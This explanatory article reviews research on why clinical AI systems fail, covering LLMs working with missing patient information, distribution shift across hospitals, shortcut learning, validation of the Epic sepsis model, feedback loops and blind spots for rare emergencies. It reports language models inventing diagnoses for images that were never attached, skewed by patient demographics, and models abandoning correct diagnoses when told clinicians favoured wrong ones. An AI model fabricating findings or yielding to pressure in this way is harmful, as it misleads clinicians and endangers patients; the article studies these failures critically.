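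Watanabe and colleagues tested no doctors because they took human performance to be "theoretically 100%". That figure is doubtful. Doctors often mention only what is abnormal, so a colleague reading a case that doesn't mention a stroke may reasonably assume there wasn't one. Some of the models' assumed values may reflect this convention, but it doesn't justify assuming the results of blood tests that nobody has reported.

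The tested models are no longer the newest, but newer models didn't always do better in this test. With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 was right on 11% of the cases that can't be settled, compared with 57% for the older GPT-4o.

### Asking for the missing fact

Recognising that a fact is missing helps only if the model then requests the right one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, covering the first visit, the first week in hospital and the long-term treatment plan. In each round, the models could request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and recommending treatment.

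The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when they made an average of 1.8 requests. They often did not read genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment.

Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that any given model would improve by asking for more, because a more capable model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better.

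The share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% in the first round to 41.6% in the third. The third round required a more precise diagnosis, so the fall doesn't mean that the models did worse with more information. In one case, they correctly identified acute myeloid leukaemia but lost credit for leaving out its subtype. The share of completely wrong diagnoses also fell, from 17.0% to 11.6%.

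Braitsch and colleagues liken the models to novice doctors, who tend to stop looking once they have a plausible explanation. They base this comparison on earlier research into how novices reason. A language model did the grading, though the researchers checked its grades against those of an experienced blood-cancer specialist.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a smaller share of failures to test ordering. In its simulated oral exams, 348 failures came from poor hypotheses, 291 from settling on a diagnosis too early and only 90 from inadequate investigation. Part of the difference may come from how failures were labelled, since a model that settles too early also stops ordering tests.

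The effect of a missing fact depends on the kind of fact. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) took 469 cases from medical exams and a journal's image quiz and hid one category of information at a time from Llama 3.3-70B. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. Exam writers tend to include a test result because it points to the answer, so a missing result probably lowers accuracy less in a routine case.

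Wong and colleagues then built a system that asks follow-up questions. It lists possible diagnoses with their probabilities and picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose four diagnoses are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A question that rules out two of them, whatever the answer, leaves 1 bit. A question that only confirms or rules out one of the four leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise, or about 1.19 bits on average, so the first question is better. The system also groups related diseases so it doesn't waste questions on telling two types of pneumonia apart.

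With all six categories of information hidden, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than the same model asking no questions. But it was only 5.7 points more accurate than the model asking ordinary follow-up questions, so about 21 of the 27 points came from asking questions at all.

The choice of question mattered much more when only one category of information was missing. On the journal's cases with imaging hidden, ordinary questions added 0.9 points and MedClarify's added 23.7. Presumably, few of the ordinary questions were about imaging, the only category with anything left to learn.

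MedClarify is designed to generate questions, about nine per case, so these results don't show that a model would detect missing information without being built to. Llama 3.3-70B is a weak model by current standards, and it ranked last of the 32 models in Braitsch and colleagues' test. A larger problem is that the "patient" was another program that supplied answers from the full record. A real patient usually can't recite a scan report, and a doctor may wait hours for one.

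Real people also don't know which facts matter. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used language models for medical advice left out or misjudged relevant facts. Written test cases avoid this problem because a doctor has already chosen what to include.

### Choosing between deciding, asking and handing over

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had models choose among these three responses. They presented each of 50 synthetic patient records with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it revealed, which gave 200 situations. They used newer models than the other experiments did, and didn't tell them how much of each record was hidden.

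| Model | Decided | Asked | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with the whole record, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients. A hospital that switched models could therefore see very different behaviour on the same patients.

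The experiment can't show which model chose best, because the data include each patient's correct diagnosis but not the correct response. Qwen asked for more information in half the situations where it already had the whole record. This may not have been a mistake, since the records contain only symptoms and medical history, and a doctor might well have asked for a blood test too. The models' settings also differed, because Yang and Wu turned off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra.

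In the 105 situations where Qwen asked for more information, it could choose one fact from a list of those still hidden. It then made a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of them, compared with 38.1% when it received a random fact instead. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 14.3 percentage points).

Yang and Wu also gave Qwen a simpler choice between deciding and abstaining. Compared with that version, the three-way choice reduced correct diagnoses from 52.5% to 39.0% of all situations and wrong diagnoses from 16.0% to 15.0%. Wrong diagnoses fell only on complete records, from 9 of 50 patients to 2. But Qwen left 25 of those 50 patients without a diagnosis because it had asked for facts that weren't there, so much of the apparent gain in safety may come from answering less often.

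In the simpler version, 25% of the 93 diagnoses Qwen made from partial records were wrong, compared with 20% of the 44 it made from complete ones. Qwen seems to have been fairly good at identifying patients it could diagnose early, although these numbers are small and it had a list of possible diseases to choose from.

Models also tend not to abstain when someone challenges their answer. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models all the evidence for 1,035 cases, one piece at a time, so it doesn't test whether models notice gaps. After each model made a diagnosis, the researchers told it that experienced clinicians favoured a particular wrong one. The model could keep its answer, change it or abstain. GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses, switching to a wrong one in 116 cases and abstaining in 43. All seven models switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they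 abstained.

The same experiment shows how much multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. Average accuracy was 76.9% when the models could choose from a list of answers and 57.0% when they had to produce the diagnosis themselves. Even the lower figure may be too high, because two doctors who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the answers that the automated grader had accepted. Most of the models were small, though, and larger ones might lose less accuracy without the list.

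### Diagnoses for images that nobody attached

Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to describe a chest X-ray, brain scan or skin photograph for 12 simulated patients, but attached no image. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models declined in about 82% of nearly 11,700 responses because there was no image, and gave a diagnosis anyway in the other 18%.

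The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's age, sex and race. When asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease, for roughly 77% of young Black patients. Claude named melanoma in nearly every response about a mole on a 65-year-old white man. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 18% unless the models invented diagnoses mostly for a few types of question, or the percentages count only the responses that contained a diagnosis.

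A doctor could run into this problem if an upload failed without warning. The model's reply would look like a reading of the scan but would be a guess based on the patient's age, sex and race.

Braitsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that models rarely invented information in their blood-cancer cases. The findings may differ because the models in their test could request more results, while Vohra's question implied that the image was already there.

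## Why does a model that works in one hospital fail in another?

A risk score can also fail on a patient with a complete record, because of distribution shift between the hospitals that supplied the model's training data and the hospital using it.

Statisticians describe the training data as a joint distribution, P(x, y). Here x is everything the model reads about a patient, and y is whether the patient has the condition. The distribution can be split in two ways:

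P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Hospitals can differ in any of four distributions, and the consequences for a model depend on which one differs. P(x) is the mix of patients, and P(y) is how common the condition is. P(y | x) is the risk for a patient with particular findings, which a risk score estimates. P(x | y) describes the findings in patients with or without the condition.

### A different mix of patients

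The mix of patients, P(x), changed abruptly in the first wave of COVID-19. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that daily alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had 35% fewer patients. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The remaining patients were sicker, so part of the increase was probably appropriate, but the researchers didn't check whether the alerts were right. COVID-19 was a new disease, so the risk that went with a given set of symptoms may have changed too. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses found the number untenable.

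The mix of patients also affects AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a revised version of the Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits around Boston. Its AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. A hospital that tests a model on all visits will therefore tend to report a higher AUROC than one that tests the same model only on inpatients.

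### A rarer disease

Now suppose only P(y), the share of patients who are ill, changes. In the background example, where 10% of patients were ill, 47% of alerts were right. On a ward of 1,000 patients where 2% are ill, the same model catches 16 of the 20 ill patients and raises false alarms for 98 of the others, so only 14% of its alerts are right.

In Dutta and colleagues' data, sepsis occurred in 3.9% of visits to the academic hospitals and 2.3% of visits to the community hospitals. The model ranked patients about equally well in both (AUROC 0.88 and 0.90). But at the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of alerts would be false at the community hospitals because sepsis was less common there.

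This is the easiest shift to correct, because a hospital that knows its own disease rate can adjust the predicted risks. An alert in the example multiplies the odds of illness by 8, since 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones trigger alerts. That raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9 on the first ward, a risk of 47%, and from 1:49 to 8:49 on the second, a risk of 14%. The adjustment makes the predicted risk accurate again, but it removes false alarms only if the hospital also raises the alert threshold.

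### The same findings, a different risk

P(y | x) can also change in ways that the overall disease rate doesn't explain. The two hospitals in the lactate example had the same overall death rate, so adjusting for that rate would not have fixed the model.

A model may also fail when it is used in a different department of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared how clinical measurements related to sepsis across nine hospital services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the measurements were significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. In some services, white cell count and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, didn't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. This is plausible because many intensive-care patients have abnormal results for other reasons.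 But statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so the percentages may exaggerate the difference. Machine-learning models maintained their performance across services better than simple scores with fixed rules.

### Shortcuts

A model that reads medical images can learn any cue that helps it during training, including cues unrelated to the disease. The best-known demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

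A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another network, trained to identify which of the two sources an X-ray came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time. The images contain plenty of clues to their source, because hospitals use different machines and metal markers. Predicting pneumonia from the source alone gave an AUROC of about 0.86, because pneumonia was much more common among the Mount Sinai patients.

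That comparison doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the shortcut, since Indiana's patients may have been harder to diagnose. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training images so that only the pneumonia rates at the two sources varied. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the model improved on its own sources but not in Indiana.

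The problem was extreme for COVID-19 models because developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and their other X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The models' AUROC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but fell to the 0.70s on images from elsewhere. To see what the models relied on, the researchers highlighted the most influential parts of each image and used a second network to alter images until they looked positive or negative. The cues included text markers at the edges of the film and the position of the patient's shoulders.

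External validation reveals a shortcut only if the cue is missing at the new site or is linked differently to the disease there. For example, many hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. A model that treats the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia could do well at all of these hospitals and still fail on a patient who walks into a clinic.

### Why asthma looked protective

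A model can also be dangerous to act on even if it is accurate at every hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models from the 1990s that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Doctors hoped to use the predictions to decide who could safely go home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

The rule described the data correctly. The hospitals treated pneumonia in people with asthma as an emergency and often sent them straight to intensive care. This care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk. P(y | x) held only under the existing care, and using the model would have changed that care.

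The researchers found the rule because one of the models was a list of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have contained similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It too rated asthma as protective, along with chest pain and heart disease, probably for the same reason. A doctor can correct such a model by editing the asthma term. Deleting asthma from the data is less reliable because other entries, such as an inhaler prescription, can carry the same information.

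External validation would probably not have caught this error. Other hospitals also treat asthma patients with pneumonia urgently, so the prediction would have been accurate there too.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

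Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

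Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. An alert was most likely to help the patients who had not received them, but the model flagged only 183 of these, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that hospitals must tune the model before using it. It considered a threshold of 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

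The argument about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63. The point about the 183 patients is fairer. Some of them might have benefited, but only if a nurse or doctor had noticed their alerts among all the others.

### What counts as sepsis, and when does it start?

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis, which no single test can confirm. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Michigan's researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,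 said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

Singh objects that Epic's definition of sepsis trained the model to predict cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. Such a model can score well just by detecting that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. The strictest calculation used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

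| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the model's alerts were right, about the same as if it had flagged patients at random. Part of the drop may have come from the shorter records available early in a stay. But in 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so an alert based on later data would usually have come after they already suspected sepsis.

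The revised model's AUROC still depends on which definition is used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores and patients and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A difference of that size between two published studies may therefore reflect only how the researchers counted cases.

### Results at other hospitals

Michigan wasn't unusual. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*). The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

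AUROC was probably lower because sepsis is harder to distinguish when the other patients are very ill too, as the researchers also suggest. A higher rate of sepsis can't lower AUROC by itself.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and between 0.60 and 0.72 at the other seven. The pattern of lower AUROC at higher sepsis rates depends heavily on those two hospitals, because the other seven, with sepsis rates from 4.0% to 8.2%, show no clear relationship between the rate and the AUROC.

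Patel and colleagues combined results from the nine hospitals and the two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below Epic's range. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported. But the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, averaged 0.79 compared with Epic's 0.80, which shows that a model can keep its accuracy at new hospitals.

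### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it with their own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. To compare results across the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

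| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Some of these figures are high partly because the researchers included emergency visits that didn't lead to admission, so they aren't directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021.

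The differences between sites were still large. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, yet its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because it had far fewer false alarms. If the sites had differed only in how common sepsis was, MetroHealth's alerts would have been right less often than Michigan's.

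The new version also seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. At the typical site, correctly flagged patients got their alert a few hours before that order. Dutta and colleagues found a larger effect when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which reduced their AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

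Both results leave out some early cases. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% elsewhere.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. When the researchers used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The second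 method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a patient's score can cross the threshold many times during one stay.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, muting them for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 were using the second.

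### When an alert changes the outcome

A model's apparent accuracy changes once clinicians act on its advice. Suppose a model predicts which of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. If no one responded to its alerts, 100 patients would deteriorate. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 others who would not. Suppose also that nurses respond to every alert, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

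| | Nobody acts on alerts | Nurses act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

Treatment prompted by the model saved 40 patients, but they now count as false alarms, so the model's accuracy seems to have fallen sharply. A hospital that judged the model on these figures might switch it off.

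Retraining on the new records could do more damage. In these records, flagged patients appear to have only a 24% risk, so the retrained model will give such patients lower scores. If nurses then respond to fewer of them, more will deteriorate. This is the asthma problem again, except that the model's own alerts prompted the treatment that made the patients look safe.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate retraining a model on data that it had influenced. After one round of retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39%. In a real hospital, the loss would depend on how often doctors follow the model's advice and how well the treatment works.

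Feedback can also make a bad model look good. For example, a model might predict that 100 patients with severe brain injuries will all die, when 30 of them would survive with full treatment. If their doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction and all 100 die, the records will show perfect predictions, and a model retrained on them would predict death with even more confidence for the next such patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way while still ranking them well by risk after deployment. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe.

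Sepsis alerts can create a milder version of this. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ function worsened. An alert may prompt those orders, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they think the effect was small because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the older version.

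A silent trial avoids feedback by running the model on current patients' data without showing clinicians its output. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. both tested the revised model this way.

### Does local retraining help?

Hospitals can avoid the feedback problem by retraining a model on their own patients before they start using it. Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's revised model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, then tested it on patients from the spring and summer of 2024. It had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the standard version that Tuttle and colleagues ran elsewhere in the same region.

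That small difference is weak evidence for retraining, because the patients and methods differed. The AUROCs in the analyses of individual scores were further apart, at 0.84 and 0.62, but the two teams calculated them differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues can't show whether retraining helps either, because all four of their health systems had adjusted the model. A fair test would run the standard and retrained versions on the same patients.

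Retraining also requires a lot of data. Dutta and colleagues' health system has nine hospitals, and it gathered its training data in five months. A small rural hospital might need years to collect as many encounters, and by then its patients and treatments could have changed.

### Can a hospital detect drift in time?

Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time at one hospital. Staff can look for it in the model's inputs, alerts or accuracy.

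Monitoring a model's inputs and alerts gives the earliest warning because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. For instance, the 43% jump in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 was visible within the first wave. But such a change doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They found that accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images available.

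Checks on inputs also can't detect every fall in accuracy. If a hospital introduces a better treatment, patients may arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before but have a lower risk of dying. The model's predicted risks are then too high, but input checks miss the problem because P(x) is unchanged.

A hospital can detect that kind of change only from outcomes, which accumulate slowly. Suppose it has 20 sepsis cases a month and a model with 80% sensitivity, so the model catches 16 of them on average. If sensitivity drops to 65%, it will catch 13 on average. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about two, so the hospital may need several months of data to be confident that the model has got worse.

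Dutta and colleagues tracked their model's accuracy weekly and detected no drift. However, their study lasted less than six months and included no disruption comparable to the pandemic. It suggests that a recently trained model can stay stable under ordinary conditions, but it didn't test whether monitoring would have caught a serious problem before it affected patients.

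## Which dangerous cases do accurate systems miss?

A hospital that monitors only a model's overall accuracy may not notice that the model misses a rare emergency. In MIMIC-III, a widely used set of 21,139 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, 13.2% of patients died, so any average across all patients mostly reflects the survivors.

Developers usually hold back some of their data for testing. If they held back 15% of these records (about 3,170), an emergency that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear about three times among them. Missing all three would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

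Training has the same weakness. Most models that predict death learn by minimising an average error, or loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the predicted risk for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient died and 0 otherwise. Every patient has equal weight, so most of the reduction in loss comes from better predictions for common types of patient.

Suppose 100 patients in a training set breathe very fast and 40 of them die, while three breathe very slowly and all three die. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, gives breathing rate a single coefficient, so as breathing rate increases, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall. It will rise, because the fast breathers far outnumber the slow ones. The model will then predict a lower risk for slow breathers than for patients who breathe normally. A more flexible model could learn that both extremes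 are dangerous, but it would have only three slow breathers to learn from.

### Test patients with dangerous vital signs

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, looked for such blind spots by creating artificial patient records. They started with the records of five real patients who had healthy vital signs and survived. A program replaced one or more of the vital signs with values that medical references class as critically high or low, for all 48 hours of the record. These altered records, and 970 cases that varied the patient's level of consciousness, made up almost all of the 177,507 test cases.

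For another 12 cases, an algorithm made a healthy patient get worse over time. At each step, it calculated how small changes to the measurements would affect one model's loss, then moved them in the direction that increased the loss fastest:

x_new = x_old + η × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the patient's record and η is the size of the step. The resulting cases included patients whose blood pressure or temperature fell steadily, and patients who breathed faster and faster. Two doctors reviewed these 12 cases and agreed that all should get a high predicted risk. They also reviewed six of the other cases, and the researchers labelled the remaining 177,489 from published normal ranges.

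The three main models were logistic regression and two neural networks. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the 48 hours of measurements in order, and the channel-wise LSTM first processes each vital sign separately. A model passed a test case if its predicted risk of death was above its alert threshold. The table shows how often each model passed.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
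|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Six vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Vital signs getting worse | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The paper's abstract reports that the mortality models missed 66% of the injuries. The main text doesn't break down that figure, but it is close to the three models' average miss rate of 67% for one critical vital sign.

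When all six vital signs were critically high, logistic regression always predicted a lower risk of death than it did for the healthy patient. Most of its coefficients are negative, including the one for temperature, so a high fever lowers the predicted risk. For 15 cases of severe brain injury, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk near zero. Logistic regression predicted a risk of at least 30% for every severe brain injury, so the more complex model wasn't always safer.

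The LSTM's score of 8 out of 12 on worsening patients overstates its performance, because the algorithm that created those cases used the LSTM's own loss and so changed the measurements to which the LSTM responds most. Even then, the LSTM's average predicted risk for the three patients with several worsening vital signs was 23%, barely above the 22% threshold.

Pias and colleagues also tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It responded better than the LSTM to single abnormal vital signs but still missed dangerously slow breathing and high temperatures. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial deaths to the data, helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Both methods rely on the deaths already in the records, so neither can train a model to recognize emergencies that rarely appear there.

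The way the researchers filled in missing vital signs may have contributed to the problem. They carried forward the last value or, if there was none, used a normal one. Some very sick patients may therefore have had normal values in the training data, which would weaken the link between abnormal values and death. The neural networks did receive indicators of which values were filled in. The paper doesn't test how much the filled-in values mattered.

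### Are invented patients a fair test?

The test cases are unlike most real patients. Somebody who breathes dangerously slowly for two days would rarely have normal oxygen levels and blood pressure throughout. Pias and colleagues measured a distance of 33.4 between the training data and the cases with several abnormal vital signs, compared with 12.4 for ordinary test patients. They acknowledge that poor performance was partly to be expected for this reason. Nearly all the cases also came from the same five patients, so the 177,507 cases provide much less evidence than the same number of independent patients would.

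The paper's labels are another weakness, most clearly in its tests of models that predict five-year survival from breast cancer. The researchers labelled patients with cancer of grade 2 or higher as likely to die. When they changed the grade of patients who had survived to grade 4, the most aggressive, the model raised an alert for only 6.7% of them, which the researchers considered insufficient. But in their own data, 2,362 of 3,002 real patients with grade 4 cancer (79%) survived for five years, so the model may well have been right to predict survival for most such patients.

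The intensive-care results are more convincing. The doctors agreed that the 12 worsening patients were at high risk, but the three models failed to flag them in 20 of 36 assessments. A predicted risk that falls as six vital signs become critical is also wrong, however the case is labelled. The study is good evidence that a model can do well on ordinary test patients and still miss dangerous cases, but it doesn't show how many real patients such a model would miss.

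A hospital can protect against the most obvious of these errors by using fixed rules alongside the model. For instance, software could alert a nurse whenever a patient's breathing rate falls below a set level, whatever risk the model predicts. Pias and colleagues suggest applying such rules first, but warn that good rules for measurements that change over time take a lot of work to write.

### Vital steps missing from good answers

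A language model can give mostly good advice but leave out the most important step. More than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

Wu and colleagues weighted errors by severity so that a good average couldn't hide such an error. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases. A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and four whose omission could cause mild harm. An answer that omits only the most important action covers six of the seven, or 86%, but its weighted recall is 20 out of 44, or 45%.

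The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing, which can only cause errors of omission, risked severe harm in only 37%, so about 63% of the cases had no single action that all three physicians considered severely harmful to leave out. If all the systems' severe errors had been omissions, they would have missed a vital action in about 8% to 66% of the cases that had one. The true figures are somewhat lower because some were errors of commission.

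One case shows what a severe error of commission might look like. A woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to a cancer drug infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could have the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving the dose more slowly, with extra medication.

The researchers also tested 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants. Specialised clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, lost less accuracy than general language models and had the lowest rates of severe error.

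Some of the omissions may be harmless, because the strict grader often counted implied actions as missing. For example, if an answer recommended a drug that can damage the kidneys but didn't mention blood tests, a doctor might order the tests anyway. Wu and colleagues suggest that such omissions are errors only if the doctor treats the answer as a complete plan. But doctors may not reliably supply what an answer omits. In the paper's randomised study, physicians who used GPT-5.4 often left out good advice it had given them.

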